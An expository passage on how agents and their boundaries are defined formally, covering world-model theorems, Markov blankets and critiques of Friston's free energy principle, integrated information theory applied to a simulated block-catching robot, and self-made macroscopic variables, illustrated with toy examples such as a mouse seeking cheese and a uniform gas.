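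The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the agent's chance of success is more than half the best possible. Goals still refer to the true states even when these are hidden, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. For the goals in the proof, it can do as well as possible by moving almost entirely at random after its first action. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

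These theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. They also don't show where the model is inside the agent. However, the same extraction procedure works for every agent that meets the assumptions, whereas researchers have to train a separate alignment map for each network. The theorems don't imply that anything with a model of its world is an agent, since a weather simulation predicts storms without pursuing a goal.

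In both the 2024 and 2025 theorems, the agent is a fixed function that receives a goal or a description of a change and returns a policy. A neural network with frozen weights could be such a function. It is not an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues if the description counts as one more input, because it then follows the same rule throughout. But if we treat each description as selecting a different policy, the network adapts to every change that can be described to it.

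## Where an agent ends and its surroundings begin

Whether a frozen network counts as adapting depends on whether its task description is part of its surroundings or part of its policy. Similarly, deciding whether a mouse that slips on ice caused its own movement requires first deciding which causes belong to the mouse. Two methods are meant to find this boundary in the system itself. One is to look for variables that statistically separate an inside from an outside, and the other is to look for the parts that constrain one another most strongly.

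### A blanket around a mouse's brain

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse's nose detects the smell on the correct side 80% of the time. Its brain chooses the detected side 90% of the time, and its legs move toward the chosen side 90% of the time. These four variables form the chain cheese → smell → brain → legs.

Someone who learns only that the brain has settled on the right can infer that the cheese is there with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If they know that the smell was on the right, the probability is 80%, and learning about the brain doesn't change it. The smell and the legs are a *Markov blanket* of the brain, because

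p(brain, cheese | smell, legs) = p(brain | smell, legs) × p(cheese | smell, legs).

In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the logic circuit, the blanket of B1 is A1, A2, C and B2. B2 is included because anyone who sees that C is 1 knows that B1 and B2 agree.

### A soup of 128 particles

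In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to separate living things from their surroundings. He divides a blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside influences and the inside does not, and *active* states, which the inside influences and the outside does not. In a cell, the membrane could provide the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active ones. In an early version of his *free energy principle*, he argues that any system with a blanket and stable long-run averages will appear to keep itself intact and to infer what is happening outside. He also argues that blankets are almost inevitable where forces act only over short distances.

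To illustrate this, Friston simulated 128 particles moving in two dimensions. Each has a position, a velocity and three numbers that represent its chemical state and fluctuate chaotically. Particles less than one unit apart can influence each other's chemical states, but a randomly chosen third of the particles cannot influence others in this way. Particles repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly if their chemical states are similar. Friction slows them down, and another force pulls them all towards the centre. With some settings they behave like a gas or a crystal, but usually they settle into a jostling cluster after about 1,000 simulated seconds.

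Friston found the blanket in four steps:

1. He recorded which particles had come close enough to influence which others at least once in the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run.
2. He linked each particle to its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.
3. He scored how strongly each particle belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and called the eight with the highest scores internal.
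4. The other particles linked to those eight formed the blanket. They were sensory if external particles could influence them, and active if not.

The blanket surrounded the internal particles, and the active particles supported the sensory ones. Friston used the chemical activity of the internal particles to predict the movements of the 82 external ones. For five of these, the prediction was better than any he obtained after reversing the external record in time. The structure stayed together when he left it alone, but broke up whenever he stopped the internal, the active or the sensory particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry.

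Friston considers this behaviour lifelike, but both results have simpler explanations. Systems that affect each other through intermediaries often synchronise. Friston himself mentions Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which did so through the beam they hung from. And since the particles attract each other only when their chemistry is similar, stopping the chemical influence removes much of the attraction that holds them together.

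Friston also chose the number of internal particles. He accepts that a system can have many blankets, since an animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. He suggests that the blankets of living things may vary unusually little, but adds that this can't be all that distinguishes them, because a stone varies little too.

### Links without independence

Friston's method finds a Markov blanket by looking at which particles can influence which others, but the definition of a Markov blanket requires statistical independence. In a graph without loops, the right links guarantee that independence. But a mouse that eats the cheese changes what it will smell next, which creates a loop, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

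Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, give a counterexample with one external variable E, one sensory variable S, one active variable A and one internal variable I:

dE/dt = −E − ⅔(S + A) + noise

dS/dt = −S − ⅔(E + A) + noise

dA/dt = −A − ⅔(S + I) + noise

dI/dt = −I − ⅔(S + A) + noise.

E and I do not appear in each other's equations, and all the links are ones Friston allows. Yet once the system has settled into its long-run pattern, E and I have a correlation of about 0.15 even among moments when S and A have the same values, because both depend on earlier values of S and A that the present values don't reveal. Biehl and colleagues also construct a system in which the inside and outside influence each other directly but are independent given the blanket, so neither the absence of direct influence nor independence given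 the blanket implies the other.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept this point in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They reply that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied linear systems with weak links. If E and I each respond to S and A with a strength of 0.1, their formula implies a remaining correlation of only about 0.005, so S and A are nearly a blanket. An exact blanket requires special arrangements, such as effects that happen to cancel. For the free energy principle to apply, certain circular flows between the inside, the blanket and the outside must also be absent. In these systems, that means each part must affect its neighbours as strongly as they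 affect it. A mouse's nose does not affect the cheese as strongly as the cheese affects the nose, and Aguilera and colleagues expect most living things to have such asymmetries.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge an ambiguity that this critique identified, but say that the critique misinterprets free energy and its minima. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define blankets using whole histories instead of momentary states. This works in the example with four equations. If E and I start out independent, they remain independent given the complete history of S and A. Beck and Ramstead agree that momentary blankets are rare, even in systems with the right links. The new definition makes blankets much more common, but it requires far more information about the boundary.

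### Whether the inside infers anything

A blanket would separate an agent from its surroundings even if the agent inferred nothing. Friston's argument for inference treats the internal states as encoding a "belief", a probability distribution over the external states. *Free energy* is the sum of two terms:

free energy = surprise + error of the belief.

Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability of the blanket and internal states. The error measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution given those states. Friston first expresses the average motion of the internal and active states in terms of the slope of surprise. Surprise can then be replaced with free energy only if the slope of the error is zero, and Friston concludes that the error itself must be zero.

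Biehl and colleagues object that this doesn't follow, just as level ground need not be at sea level. They show that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that some systems that meet both blanket conditions have no suitable belief. Friston and colleagues find the first result unremarkable, and reply that one has to distinguish exact from approximate inference. But if the error has no upper limit, it is hard to see why the process counts as an approximation.

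In newer versions of the theory, the belief depends on the average or most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues point out that one can calculate this state from the blanket alone. The internal states then predict the outside no better than the blanket does, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to them.

Aguilera and colleagues add that an average direction of motion may be of little use for predicting what one system will do. They compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which doesn't predict what a particular animal will do next. In their simulations, the path implied by the principle soon diverged from the system's actual path.

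### A statistical blanket and a physical boundary

Even an exact blanket may not be a boundary in the ordinary sense. In the logic circuit, B2 is part of B1's blanket, but it is a gate in another branch and doesn't enclose B1. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) use "Pearl blankets" for blankets that serve as tools for statistical inference and "Friston blankets" for those meant to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains in a summary with the same title that conclusions about what exists need metaphysical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

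In the mouse example, if a draught both spreads the smell and chills the brain directly, the blanket must include the draught too. A model that omits the draught gives a blanket made of smell and legs, although the animal is the same. The blanket is therefore first a property of the model, and it describes the animal only if the model includes the right variables and links.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but see a continuum between the two kinds of blanket. Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), emphasises the difference between observing and intervening. To work out what its actions do, an agent needs a causal model of its own boundary as well as of the world. The commentary concludes that the blanket depends on the observer.

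Some defenders of the theory don't expect blankets to coincide with the skin. *The Markov blankets of life* argues that a living thing consists of blankets within blankets, and that these may extend to parts of its environment. If so, when a person uses a stick, as in the case Abel and colleagues raised, finding a blanket doesn't settle whether the stick is part of the agent, since one blanket may include it and another may leave it out.

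### Borders drawn by integrated information

*Integrated information theory*, or IIT, began as a theory of consciousness. It looks for a border using interventions. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, apply it to agents. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of elements, such as logic gates, and hold everything outside it in its present state.
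2. Set the elements to every possible combination of states, each equally often (as for effective information), and record what follows.
3. For each element or combination of elements in its present state, measure how much it narrows down the set's previous and next states. Keep only the part that vanishes if one splits the combination into independent pieces. This part is called φ.
4. Divide the set in two and disable all the links from one part to the other. Measure how much this changes the results of step 3. Φ is the change for the division that makes the least difference.
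5. Repeat this for other sets. A set with a higher Φ than any that overlaps with it has a causal border around it.

Suppose switches X and Y copy each other at every step, and a third switch, Z, copies Y. Disabling either link between X and Y changes what they do, so together they have a Φ above zero. Z has no links to X or Y, so a cut that disables only links in that direction changes nothing, and the set of all three has a Φ of zero. The border therefore runs around X and Y. The XNOR circuit also has a Φ of zero, because it has no loops.

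### A robot made of 72 gates

Albantakis and colleagues studied a simulated robot that moves left or right beneath falling blocks. It has to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid those of widths 4 and 5. Its two sensors detect only whether a block is directly overhead. An evolutionary algorithm produced a network with three inner elements, A, B and C, that caught or avoided blocks correctly 97.7% of the time.

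To compare two levels of description, the researchers built each inner element and each of the two motors out of 10 to 17 logic gates. Each group of gates takes four small steps to do what the original element did in one. Counting the sensors, the robot has 72 gates, 43 of them in A, B and C. The table shows the results for one state of the robot.

| | A, B and C as boxes, every fourth step | Their 43 gates, every step |
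|---|---|---|
| Elements and combinations with φ above zero | 5 | 55 |
| Average φ | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Φ | 0.213 | 0.032 |

Φ is more than six times as high for the boxes as for the gates, although the weakest division cuts the same link in both cases. The cut affects only the two gates it separates, but with the boxes it also changes how A and C constrain B. Part of the increase in Φ therefore comes from looking at four steps at once.

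The border excludes the sensors, which receive nothing from the inner elements, and the motors, which send nothing back. Adding either would reduce Φ to zero. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors are technically part of the environment. In a Markov blanket, by contrast, the sensory and active states form the boundary.

They also looked for the cause of a move to the left, which requires one motor to be on and the other off. Among the gates, each motor's output has its own immediate cause, but the combination of outputs has none. Among the boxes, the combination's immediate cause is the previous state of a sensor and of boxes A and C. They concluded that only the higher level, that of the boxes, explains why the robot moved left. But when they traced the gates' causes further back, the output gates of the boxes stood out every fourth step, so the gate-level record contains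 clear signs of the higher level.

### Objections to Φ

The most practical objection is that the calculation quickly becomes impossible. The 43 gates form almost nine trillion possible sets, and each set can be divided in many ways, so Albantakis and colleagues had to use shortcuts that relied on the robot's design. They acknowledge that a smaller set of gates, or a level between gates and boxes, might have a higher Φ. They showed that the sensors and motors lie outside the border, but did not determine exactly where it runs among the gates.

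Φ also depends on wiring that behaviour may not reveal. Someone could replace the robot's inner network with one that stores every sensor reading and passes the whole record through layers of gates without any loops. In trials of limited length, the robot could make the same moves, but the new network's Φ would be zero. Defenders of IIT can reply that they want to measure how a system constrains itself, not how it behaves. But anyone using Φ to find agents would still have to say that only the original robot has a border, even though both robots behave the same way in these trials.

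A high Φ does not show that a system pursues anything. Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough network of simple XOR gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, accepted this. Such a network might have a very firm border and still fail the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, which requires a policy to respond to its consequences.

The theory also calculates Φ separately for each state, so a border can move or disappear as the robot's state changes, even if its wiring stays the same.

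### Variables that a system makes for itself

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, think that the free energy principle and the good regulator theorem leave it unclear what belongs to a system and what belongs to an observer's description of it. They propose that an agent reduces its own microscopic details to a few macroscopic variables, a process they call *internal coarse-graining*, and that these variables then constrain what its parts do. They stress that the constraints add no new physical forces.

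Horibe and Suzuki's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, before the oxygen runs out. Bacteria can evolve a weaker response if warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the link between warmth and respiration comes from how the bacterium is organised, since the laws of physics alone don't require it. In their view, an agent anticipates a state and corrects itself when the actual state differs.

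Horibe and Suzuki don't offer a procedure for drawing an agent's border. Their proposal suggests that the agent includes the parts that produce these variables or respond to them, such as the bacterium's temperature-sensitive genes. But observers still have to discover the variables, and they have to choose what to measure when they use the statistical measures Horibe and Suzuki recommend, including effective information. Horibe and Suzuki also treat designed systems as a separate case, because people set the goals. By that standard, two physically identical robots could differ in agency if one had evolved and engineers had built the other.

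### Flames, gases and bodies that replace their matter

In 2013 Friston argued that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas molecules from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. A blanket, as he defines it, is a set of specific particles, and the links between them must change more slowly than their states. A mouse also replaces its molecules, but much more slowly, so it can have a blanket for a while.

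Beck and Ramstead remove this restriction. Their algorithm labels each small element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its environment, and lets the labels change over time. It looks for the labels that give the simplest description of the overall behaviour. In a simulation of a burning fuse, it correctly labelled the parts as the flame moved. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time, whatever they are made of. A candle flame could therefore count as an object, as could a mouse that had replaced every molecule in its body.

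A patch of uniform gas has the opposite problem, because blankets are too easy to find. In an ideal gas at a fixed temperature, the molecules' positions and velocities at any one moment are independent of one another. Any group of molecules is therefore independent of any other, whichever molecules are chosen as the blanket between them. One can also divide the container into small cells and follow their densities. If each cell affects only its neighbours, a thick enough layer of cells around any patch will separate it from the gas beyond the layer. Beck and Ramstead themselves say that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system in two.

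Nobody could calculate Φ for a real gas, but symmetry suggests that, away from the walls, every patch of the same size and shape would have the same Φ. Then either the whole gas would have the highest value or many overlapping patches would tie, so no single patch would stand out.

| Method | A patch of uniform gas | An agent that replaces its material |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket of particular particles | Molecules soon carry it away | It lasts only while the replacement is slow |
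| Blanket with changing labels | It could go anywhere, and no patch gives a simpler description than another | The labels pass to the new material |
| Highest Φ | Patches of the same shape tie | The border stays if the new parts follow the same rules and are in the same states |
| Self-made variables | Probably none, since the gas anticipates nothing | The border can last as long as the variables do |

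The result for Φ assumes that each new part takes over the role of an old one, as when an engineer swaps one AND gate for another. A growing animal also gains and loses cells, so comparing its border from one week to the next requires first deciding which new cells correspond to which old ones.
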